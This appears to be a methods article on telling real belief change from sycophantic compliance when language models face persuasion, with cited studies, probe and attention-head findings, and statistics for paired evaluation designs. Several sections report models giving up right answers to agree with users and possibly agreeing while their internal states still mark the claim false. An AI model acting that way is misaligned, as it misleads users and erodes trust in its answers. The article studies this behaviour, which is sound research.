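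The persuasive message was also still in the context at the third question, so the model could have read it again. To find out why the model keeps its new answer, a researcher can copy the transcript and delete either the argument or the model's concession. If deleting the concession brings back the old answer, the model was mostly staying consistent with what it had just said.

### Questions that follow from the new claim

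If Rome is further north than New York, it has more daylight in June, and a plane flying due west from Rome will reach America north of New York. A researcher can ask about these consequences without mentioning the original question, and can ask the same questions after a matched placebo text as a control. Adding a few questions unrelated to the claim, such as which city is larger, also helps, because a general disturbance would change those answers too.

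Models don't always draw the right consequences from their own answers, so the results need a benchmark. Say that when a model picks Rome unprompted, 80% of its answers to the related questions fit Rome, and when it picks New York, 20% do. An argument raises its direct answers for Rome from 10% to 60%. If the new answers carried over as well as unprompted ones do, the share of related answers that fit Rome should rise from

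$$0.1 \times 80\% + 0.9 \times 20\% = 26\%$$

to

$$0.6 \times 80\% + 0.4 \times 20\% = 56\%.$$

If the share rises only to 38%, that is 12 of the expected 30 points, or 40% of the expected carry-over. The benchmark matters most for small models, which often answered related requests inconsistently in Smolin and Wilder's experiments even though nobody had argued with them.

A low score on the related questions is more informative than a high one, because a model can work out the consequences of a claim it doesn't accept. To check for this, the researcher can ask the model in a separate session to suppose that Rome is further north. If it answers the related questions just as consistently, a high score after the argument could also come from a model that doesn't accept the claim.

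### The same dispute without the user

A researcher can also remove the pressure to agree with the user. In a fresh session, the model reads both positions and judges which is right, with no sign that the person asking holds either. If the argument for Rome convinced the model in the original conversation, it should usually choose Rome as a judge too.

Kim and Khashabi ran this comparison in *Challenging the Evaluator*. They had eight models answer questions from five multiple-choice datasets and write out their reasoning, then paired each answer with a conflicting one from another model. About half of the original answers were right, and when the original was wrong, the conflicting one was right. In the conversation condition, the model that gave the original answer received the other model's full reasoning as a follow-up message from the user. In the judge condition, the same model received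 the question and both answers in a single prompt and chose the more accurate answer.

| Model | Right answers lost, conversation | Right answers lost, judge | Wrong answers corrected, conversation | Wrong answers corrected, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% | 49.0% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% | 46.6% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3% | 43.4% | 91.6% | 69.7% |
| Average of eight models | 45.2% | 31.1% | 66.4% | 55.7% |

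These rates limit how many of the changes could have carried over. As a judge, GPT-4.1 preferred the other answer in 13.4% of the cases where its own was right. Even if it had also switched in conversation in all of those cases, they would make up only 57% of its switches away from a right answer in conversation. As a judge, it therefore rejected at least 43% of the wrong answers it had accepted from a user. Llama 3.3 70B rejected at least 46%.

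Removing the user mainly made the models less likely to switch answers. The signal detection criterion $c$ rose from −0.15 to 0.18, while the sensitivity $d'$ rose only from 0.54 to 0.64. The models abandoned fewer right answers, but they also corrected fewer wrong ones.

Besides the user's presence, the two conditions differ in that the model in conversation has already given an answer, which may anchor it. That may be why GPT-4o mini accepted the other answer more often as a judge. As with the legal appeals described earlier, researchers should also show the judge the pair in both orders.

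The clearest sign of compliance comes from two messages that named the same answer without giving reasons. A formal message gave only the answer and asked the model to weigh it against its earlier analysis, and the models adopted the answer 24.1% of the time. When the user wrote "The answer should be C", they adopted it 84.5% of the time. For GPT-4.1 nano, the rates were 19.4% and 93.9%. The reminder of the earlier analysis may account for some of the difference, but the reasons can't, because there were none. (The study's "Are you sure?" message, mentioned earlier, also named the other answer.)

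A smaller change is to vary only whose opinion it is, as *BASIL* does with its user and third-party conditions. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared "I believe" with "they believe" in seven open models. The models agreed with a wrong opinion 13.6% more often on average when it was the user's own.

### Tasks in which the belief should affect an action

A model that has come to accept an argument for veganism should be more likely to book a vegan restaurant when a user asks it to arrange a dinner. The control is the same booking task after a matched conversation without the argument. The request shouldn't mention the earlier discussion, since that would encourage the model to act consistently with what it said.

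*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* used tasks of this kind. Models stated their views on moral dilemmas and on whether to answer sensitive requests, and also chose between tools or actions that implied one view or the other. They did both again after another model had tried to persuade them for ten rounds. In a separate experiment, models read long political texts, and the questions and tasks were about policy. The table shows how often the stated view and the action changed.

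| Model | Stated view, persuasion | Action, persuasion | Stated view, reading | Action, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.7% | 43.3% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.2% | 37.8% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 37.8% | 25.0% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 19.4% | 6.7% | 15.6% |

GPT-5's results look like partial compliance, since it often changed its stated view without changing its actions. But Claude's actions changed more often than its stated views did, which compliance in words alone can't explain. The experiment had no rerun with a neutral conversation, so some of the changes in both columns may be noise. The totals also don't show whether the views and actions changed on the same questions.

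For GPT-5 and Claude, the persuader's technique significantly affected stated views (p = 0.004) but not actions (p = 0.98). Stated views changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Both results suggest that the changes in action depended more on the conversation's length than on what the persuader said.

To check whether content about each survey topic mattered, the researchers in the reading experiment replaced the sentences most similar in meaning to that topic with a note that the text was redacted. Grok 4 still changed its stated view in 83 to 90% of cases after reading conservative texts, about as often as with the full text. It seems to have adopted the general outlook of the texts without needing arguments about the particular topic. However, similarity in meaning is only a rough guide to relevance, and the remaining sentences may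 have contained general principles that applied to the topic. The researchers measured every change immediately and left open how long the changes last.

### Persuasion followed by an unrelated task

Jeong and colleagues tested whether persuasion affects later tasks that have nothing to do with the argument. They used an agent, a model that carries out tasks using tools, running on GPT-4.1 nano. The agent first read an argument against its own position on a topic such as online privacy, a neutral text with the same sequence of turns, or nothing. It then either wrote a program or researched an unrelated question on the web.

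| Measure | No added text | Neutral text | Persuasive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, time | 83.1 s | 61.5 s | 95.9 s |
| Web research, sites visited | 2.47 | 2.08 | 2.42 |
| Coding, time | 21.4 s | 51.0 s | 25.2 s |
| Coding, average size of a revision | 8.3 | 5.0 | 7.9 |

Compared with the neutral text, persuasion increased web research time by 56% and the number of sites by 16%, and it halved coding time. All of these differences are statistically significant. But on most measures, the agents that read the argument behaved much like those that read nothing, while those that read the neutral text behaved differently. The differences may therefore be due more to the neutral text than to persuasion. An unsuitable placebo creates the same risk when researchers count flips.

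The increase in web activity also appeared whether or not the agent had changed its position, and the types of agent that were easiest to persuade didn't show reliably larger effects (p = 0.083 to 0.854 across the measures). A new belief therefore probably didn't cause the differences. A view about privacy law has no bearing on how many websites to consult about quitting smoking, so this design can detect side effects of a conversation but can't show that a belief carried over.

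Jeong's group also ran the web task without persuasion, giving the agent a prewritten statement of belief or disbelief just before it started. Agents given the belief statement ran 3.2 searches on average, compared with 4.4 for disbelief and 4.3 for a neutral statement. Persuasion had increased searching, so this drop is further evidence that the increase didn't come from adopting the belief.

### Looking for the change inside the model

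With open models, researchers can look for the change in the activations, the numbers that each layer of the model computes and passes to the next. They can use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. They could, for example, run a probe on "Rome is further north than New York" before and after the argument, with a placebo transcript as a control. A second control instructs the model to say "Rome" whatever the evidence. If the probe's output changes just as much under this instruction, the probe is detecting the planned reply rather than a change in belief.

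Wang and colleagues used another tool, the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which answer scores highest there. They gave the seven models MMLU questions along with a user's wrong opinion, and the models agreed with the opinion 63.7% of the time on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the model's preferences with and without the opinion diverged at around layers 16 to 19.

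With the opinion in the prompt, Llama never developed a strong preference for the right answer. The evidence fits better with the opinion steering Llama before it settles on an answer than with Llama settling on the right answer and then suppressing it. The paper describes the effect as an override of learned knowledge, but in a strict override, the right answer would lead in the middle layers and then lose.

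Wang's group also swapped activations between runs with and without the user's opinion. Inserting activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36%, and the reverse swap made the model sycophantic on questions asked without an opinion. This confirms that the activations carry the effect but doesn't show where it begins, because the group swapped them at layer 32, where the answer is almost finished.

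*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) makes a stronger case for hidden disagreement. The study examined attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text, in twelve open models. It ranked the heads by how differently they responded to true and false statements, and again by how differently they responded to users with right and wrong opinions. The two rankings shared a median of 67% of their top heads. Silencing the 13 shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging isolated statements stayed at about 70%.

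These heads clearly help Gemma resist a mistaken user, but it is less certain that they detect the error when Gemma gives in. The rankings average over all the wrong opinions, and Gemma normally rejected most of them, so the signal could come mainly from those cases. Comparing only the cases where Gemma agreed would test the claim in the title more directly. The accuracy result for Qwen3-8B is also uninformative, because the model scored 50% on true-or-false statements with and without the heads, which is no better than guessing.

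Pandey also compared two versions of Llama 70B that differ only in their later training. Agreement with wrong users fell from 39% in version 3.1 to 3.5% in version 3.3, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. Training can therefore greatly reduce sycophancy while leaving most of this structure in place.

The evidence doesn't extend to every persuasion test. On contested questions of opinion with no right answer, agreement involved a nearly unrelated pattern of activity, and silencing the heads had small and inconsistent effects. All the tests also used a single turn, so they don't show what happens inside a model that gives an answer and then abandons it.

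### Hidden disagreement or a misleading probe

Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model agrees while a probe still marks the statement as false. The model may be hiding its disagreement. If so, it should go back to treating Canberra as the capital when it acts as a judge, answers related questions or books a flight to the capital.

The other possibility is that the probe measures something that usually goes along with truth. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a search for a pattern in the activations that could pick out right answers. Comparing questions followed by the right answer with questions followed by no answer produced a very consistent pattern. But when the researchers used it to choose among four options, Gemma 2 2B scored only 27.6%, close to chance, because the pattern mostly reflected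 whether any answer was present. Comparing right answers with wrong ones produced a less consistent pattern that scored 66.5%.

Other work points to different confusions. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, and reports that some false outputs look much like true ones inside the model. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) uses a control that could expose some of them. It trains one classifier on a model's own activations and another on representations from outside the model, both to predict whether the model will answer correctly. If the second predicts just as well, the first may only be detecting how hard the question is.

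Another difficulty is that arguments change the pattern a probe relies on. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the difference between a model's activations just before it supported a true answer and just before it supported a false one. In four models, adding a relevant text changed the direction of this difference, and texts that contradicted what the model had learned changed it more than texts that agreed. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) also found that such directions are sensitive to context. A probe trained on isolated statements may therefore be least reliable just after a model has read a counterargument.

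Results on sycophancy itself conflict. Pandey trained probes on sycophancy and used them to detect false statements. In three models, the probes ranked a true and a false example correctly 83 to 85% of the time. In a fourth, Qwen2.5-1.5B, they did so only 61% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues report in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) that truth probes work across most subjects but fail on sycophantic lying. Differences in the probes' training material may explain the conflict, which is a good reason to test a probe on known cases of compliance before using it to explain new ones.

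It is more useful to check whether the probe predicts the model's behavior in other settings. If the model goes back to Canberra when acting as a judge mainly in the cases where the probe still classified Sydney as false, the probe has detected something relevant to the model's answers. If the probe's output is unrelated to which answers revert, calling it the model's real belief doesn't help explain those answers.

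### What a behavioral definition can settle

Under the working definition of belief, these tests can establish how far a change extends. If a model answers Rome to the user, to a stranger and as a judge, and its answer to the daylight question fits Rome too, its belief has changed within that context, and no further fact about sincerity is needed. If it answers Rome only to the user who argued for it, it has a disposition to agree with that user, and its answer about the cities is otherwise unchanged.

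Many models will fall in between, and the definition sets no minimum number of settings a change must reach to count as a change of belief. Researchers have to choose and name the settings in advance, preferably ones that matter for how people will use the model. If a model is going to review medical claims, for instance, its verdict as a reviewer matters more than what it concedes in conversation.

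Behavior also can't distinguish a model that accepts a claim from one that plays along perfectly in every setting tested. The two could differ only in untested settings or inside the model, and an internal difference would still need interpreting. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* argues that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question, and that in many situations a system would need to track the truth to do its job. On that view, persuasion tests should focus on tasks that a model would fail if it held the false belief. For example, a model that is only playing along with the claim that Sydney is Australia's capital can repeat the claim in conversation, but it would have to act on the knowledge that the capital is Canberra to book the right flight to the Australian parliament.

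## Combining the controls in one study

An invented study of 300 two-option items can show how these controls fit together. The target model answers each item once, and that committed answer stays in the transcript. The researcher then makes four copies of each transcript, which differ only in the user's next message, and asks the model to answer again in the same format. Any argument supports the option the model rejected. The researcher pads the bare conclusion with filler so that all three texts have the same length.

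| User's message | Items that flipped | Flip rate | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, simply asked again | 18 | 6% | 6 points |
| Neutral filler | 27 | 9% | 3 points |
| Bare opposing conclusion | 54 | 18% | 9 points |
| Full argument | 93 | 31% | 13 points |

Of the 31 points, 6 come from instability, 3 from the added text, 9 from the assertion and 13 from the reasons, which is the content effect. A study without controls would report 31%, and one whose only control was deleting the user's message would report an effect of 25 points.

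These figures divide the flip rate into parts, but we can't use them to pick out 39 particular items that the reasons flipped. If the model wavers on an item, its answer may flip in one copy of the transcript and not in another by chance.

### Why the split isn't unique

Suppose the researcher adds a fifth condition, which asserts the opposing conclusion without any filler, and 12% of answers flip. The rise from 6% to 18% can now be divided in two ways. Adding the filler first attributes 3 points to the filler and 9 to the assertion, as in the table. Adding the assertion first attributes 6 points to each. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the filler has a larger effect when the message also asserts an answer, so neither feature has a single effect.

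The 13 points for the reasons are likewise the effect of adding reasons to a text that already names the answer. Reasons with no stated conclusion might add more or less. Averaging over every order would produce one set of numbers, but they would be harder to interpret, so it is better to choose the order that fits the question. Arguments normally state their conclusion, so a study of reasons should include it in both conditions.

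Subtraction also fails when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. A second model might flip 90% of the time after the bare conclusion and 95% after the argument. The reasons would add only 5 points, but the rate could have risen by at most 10.

| Measure of the reasons' effect | First model, 18% to 31% | Second model, 90% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 13 | 5 |
| Share of the remaining answers that flipped | 16% | 50% |
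| Change in log-odds | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Depending on the measure, the reasons had more effect on the first model, more on the second, or about the same on both. Studies should therefore publish all the rates and avoid ranking models by content effect when their rates after the bare conclusion are far apart.

### Testing the 13 points on paired items

Every item went through both conditions, so we can compare the results item by item.

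| | Flips after the argument | Doesn't flip after the argument | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips after the bare conclusion | 39 | 15 | 54 |
| Doesn't flip after the bare conclusion | 54 | 192 | 246 |
| Total | 93 | 207 | 300 |

The 39 items that flipped both times and the 192 that never flipped contribute nothing to the difference. It comes entirely from the 54 items that flipped only under the argument and the 15 that flipped only under the assertion. If the reasons had no effect, an item in either group would be equally likely to fall in the other. McNemar's test checks whether the split is too uneven for that. With $b = 54$ and $c = 15$,

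$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{39}{\sqrt{69}} = 4.70.$$

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about three times in a million. The standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{69-5.07}}{300} \approx 2.7 \text{ points},$$

so the 95% interval is 13 ± 1.96 × 2.7, or about 8 to 18 points.

Treating the conditions as two independent samples would ignore the pairing. The standard error would be

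$$\sqrt{\frac{0.31 \times 0.69}{300} + \frac{0.18 \times 0.82}{300}} \approx 3.5 \text{ points},$$

with an interval of about 6 to 20. The result would still be significant, but an unpaired study would need about 1.7 times as many items in each condition to match the paired one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing whenever two models answer the same questions, because they tend to find the same ones hard. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the saving on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. The unpaired formula asked for a median of 2.15 times as many questions. Two conditions run on the same model should benefit for the same reason.

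The normal approximation behind these formulas is adequate here, but it can mislead in borderline cases and small samples. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, the approximate p-value was 0.049 and the exact one 0.054. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with 100 questions and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. When nothing flips, the usual formula also gives an interval of zero width. For 0 flips in 300 items, the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives Bowyer et al. recommend, runs from 0% to 1.3%.

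The same variance tells a researcher how many items to plan for. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ at the 5% level, the number is about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,\mathrm{Var}(d)}{\delta^2},$$

where $d$ is an item's result under the argument minus its result under the assertion, so it is 1, 0 or −1. Its variance here is 0.213, which means that about 100 items would have been enough to detect 13 points. Detecting 5 points would take about 700, if the share of items that flip in only one condition stayed the same. Kotawala warns that three of five common formulas and calculators give half the correct number if the user simply multiplies their output by one minus the correlation to allow for pairing.

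### More items or more samples per item

So far the model has given one reply per item in each condition. With $K$ replies, the standard error becomes

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}\right)}.$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance between items in the true effect of the reasons, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance from sampling one reply in each condition. A pilot study with repeated samples can estimate both. Suppose that $\sigma^2$ is 0.150 and $\omega^2$ is 0.063, which add up to the variance of 0.213.

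| Items | Replies per item in each condition | Total replies in each condition | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 2.7 points |
| 300 | 5 | 1,500 | 1.8 points |
| 300 | 20 | 6,000 | 1.5 points |
| 1,500 | 1 | 1,500 | 1.2 points |
| 75 | 20 | 1,500 | 3.1 points |

For a given number of replies, new items always reduce the error more than repeats do, because they average out both kinds of variation. But new items aren't free, since someone has to write and check a question, an argument and its matched control. If preparing an item costs $r$ times as much as collecting one more reply in both conditions, the best number of replies is

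$$K = \sqrt{r\,\sigma^2/\omega^2}.$$

With $r = 10$, that is about five.

Two recent papers seem to disagree about the value of repeating questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that sampling noise was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing the questions and averaging many replies cut the smallest statistically significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that running every MMLU question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget first on new questions and then on new wordings.

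The two results are compatible. Wang's comparisons used a fixed set of questions, and pairing had removed most of the variation in difficulty, so most of the remaining variation was sampling noise. Messing was estimating the accuracy of single models, where most of the variation comes from differences in question difficulty, and could still add questions. A persuasion study is paired, like Wang's comparisons, so repeats are worthwhile once the researcher runs out of good items.

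Repeating only some tasks can also make repeats more efficient. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this and uses the disagreements between runs to tighten the interval. On a programming benchmark, this made the median interval 30.6% narrower for the same 1,100 outputs. Repeats are also more useful for measures that aren't simple averages. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives the best balance for a measure in which part of the noise is squared. Repeats reduce that part even when the total number of calls is fixed.

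Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for repeats. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Setting the temperature to zero rounds each chance to 0 or 1, which removes the sampling noise but triples the variance between questions.

### Replies and items that belong together

Repeated replies to one item aren't independent evidence, as the earlier comparison with survey sampling showed. The simplest remedy is to average the replies within each item and analyze the 300 averages. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the data, has to redraw whole items with all their replies.

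Items can also belong together, for example when several questions concern one passage or a researcher builds many arguments from one template. The standard error should then add up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i \in g}(d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2},$$

where $g$ runs over the groups and $d_i$ is item $i$'s difference between conditions. On one reading test, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

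Researchers planning a study can estimate that grouping the items multiplies the variance by roughly $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of items per group and $\rho$ is the correlation between items in the same group. If the 300 items came from 60 passages and $\rho$ were 0.2, the variance would be 1.8 times as large, and the interval for the content effect would widen from 8–18 points to 6–20.

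Qiu (2026) tested such predictions on real evaluations in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. Scores on 100 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. With only ten templates, resampling whole templates gave 95% intervals that contained the right value only 85% of the time. A persuasion study with three argument templates therefore can't reliably measure the variation between templates, no matter how many questions it uses with each one.

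### Arguments and wordings as samples

The interval of 8 to 18 points describes what would happen with other items of the same kind, but it assumes the same wording of the user's message. If the researcher wants a conclusion about arguments in general, the wordings are also a sample from a larger set. Say that the content effect varies between equally good wordings with a standard deviation of 4 points. The standard error with $V$ wordings is then

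$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{2.7^2 + \frac{4^2}{V}}.$$

With one wording, the standard error is 4.8 points and the interval runs from about 4 to 22. Adding more items could not bring the error below 4 points. Using five wordings, each on 60 of the items, lowers it to 3.2 points without any extra replies. Both conditions for an item should use the same wording, apart from the reasons.

Messing shows that ignoring this source of error does more harm as a study grows. In simulations based on votes between pairs of chatbots, intervals from a single grading model and prompt contained the right value only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons, because they had narrowed around the result for that one setup. Messing treats items and wordings as random samples, but treats models and temperatures as fixed because researchers usually choose them deliberately. The wordings must all measure the same thing, so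 they shouldn't include a prompt that changes the answer format.

Arguments need similar treatment. If each item has its own argument, differences between arguments are already part of the variation between items. But if one model wrote all the arguments, the results apply only to that model's arguments. The researcher needs several writers to generalize further, and several arguments per item to find out whether the effect on an item depends on the particular argument.

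A mixed-effects model can handle all of this in one analysis. In a simple version, the log-odds of a flip are

$$\beta_{\text{condition}} + u_{\text{item}} + v_{\text{wording}},$$

where $u$ and $v$ are random differences between items and wordings. The effect of the condition should also be free to vary by item and wording, since otherwise the interval will usually be too narrow. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the American standards agency, recommends stating whether a result describes the questions in the test or the wider population they represent. Mixed models often gave narrower intervals for the wider population, but they depend on more assumptions than simple averages do.

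### Refusals, grading errors and many comparisons

Some replies won't contain an answer. Dropping them can bias the result if the argument causes refusals, so the study should report them as a third outcome in every condition. Worst-case bounds then show how much they could change the result. Suppose 12 of the replies counted as unflipped after the argument, and 3 of those after the bare conclusion, were refusals. The content effect then lies between 12 and 17 points, depending on which refusals we count as flips. Huang and Zhang excluded invalid replies but ran a similar check wherever the invalid rate with the user's line differed from the control's by more than 2 points. Their main yes/no and forced-choice effects kept the same sign under this check.

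Replies that hit a length limit cause the same problem. In the audit of SycEval, moving the formatting instruction raised Qwen3-4B's share of cut-off replies from 21% to 38%, and a cut-off reply counted as not caving. Gupta and colleagues adjusted for cut-off replies to check whether they explained the difference between their two models, but the estimate changed only from −6.1 to −6.3 points.

A grading model's errors usually shrink the measured effect if they are equally common in every condition. If the grader misses 10% of real flips and wrongly records a flip in 2% of the other replies, a true difference of 13 points appears as 13 × (0.90 − 0.02), or about 11.4. Unequal errors can make an effect appear where none exists. Replies to a full argument often discuss the opposing answer at length, which could raise the rate of wrongly recorded flips to 8% in that condition. If the rate stayed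 at 2% in another condition, and both had a true flip rate of 18%, they would appear to differ by about 5 points.

People therefore need to check a sample of replies from each condition without knowing which condition they came from. Gupta's group had four people label 48 replies. The grader agreed with the majority about as well as the labelers agreed with each other, but eight replies per condition are too few to show that the grader's errors were equally common across conditions. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) offers a way to choose the sample size. It treats the human labels as the real measurement and the model's grades as predictors, so even a mediocre grader reduces the number of labels needed. A two-option test can avoid grader errors by asking for a final line in a fixed format that a simple program can read.

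Four conditions give six pairwise comparisons per model, or 60 across ten models. If nothing had any effect, we would still expect about three results with p < 0.05. Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/60, the next with 0.05/59, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The contrast between the argument and the bare conclusion would pass easily.

A statistical correction can't undo a choice of tests made after seeing the data. Huang and Zhang acknowledge this limitation for their nine headline tests, which they selected after a first analysis. *FutureBench* (2026), a study of how often models adopt false answers from a text, names one McNemar comparison as primary and labels the rest exploratory. A persuasion study can do the same by choosing its main contrast in advance.

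### When a difference isn't significant

The 3 points attributed to added text need more caution than the 13 attributed to reasons. If 20 items flipped only after the filler and 11 only when the user said nothing, McNemar's z is 1.62 (p = 0.11), so the difference isn't significant. Extra text may still have an effect, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 6.6 points.

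To show that an effect is negligible, the researcher needs an equivalence test. They first choose the largest difference they would ignore, say 5 points, and then test whether the data rule out a change of 5 points or more in either direction. At the 5% level, this means checking that the whole 90% interval lies between −5 and 5. Here it runs from about 0 to 6, so the study has not shown whether the text matters.

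With 1,000 items and the same rates, the 90% interval would be 1.3 to 4.7 points. The effect would then differ significantly from zero but be small enough to ignore by the chosen standard.

The researcher should set the margin before seeing the results, based on what size of effect would matter in practice. Besides the ±4.5-point test described earlier, Gupta's group ran one on fewer items with a margin of ±15.2 points. Even passing that test would not have ruled out a large effect, and the group rightly called the result unresolved.

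### What to report and the cheapest adequate design

A persuasion study should report:

- the number of items and sources, and how the researcher selected them
- the exact text of every condition, including its length and position
- the flip rate in every condition, separately for right and wrong first answers where there is a right answer
- the two counts of items that flipped in only one condition, with the difference and its interval
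- the number of replies per item, the temperature, the model version and the dates
- refusals, cut-off replies and grading errors in each condition
- the main contrast chosen in advance, and how many other comparisons the researcher made

The smallest design that supports a claim about the effect of reasons has two conditions, the full argument and a text of the same length and tone that states the same conclusion without reasons. In both, the model commits to the same answer before it reads the text. The researcher runs the two conditions at the same time and uses the same readout for each. The no-message and filler conditions help explain the rest of the flip rate, but the researcher doesn't need them to calculate the 13-point contrast.

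One reply per item in each condition is enough, and the researcher can spread several wordings across the items without collecting more replies. A study with 100 items would take 300 replies, including the first answers, and would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 13-point effect. Detecting a 5-point effect with the same probability would take about 2,100 replies.

This design can't show that the model followed the reasoning. Testing that requires a third condition with a corrupted argument, which adds one more reply per item.
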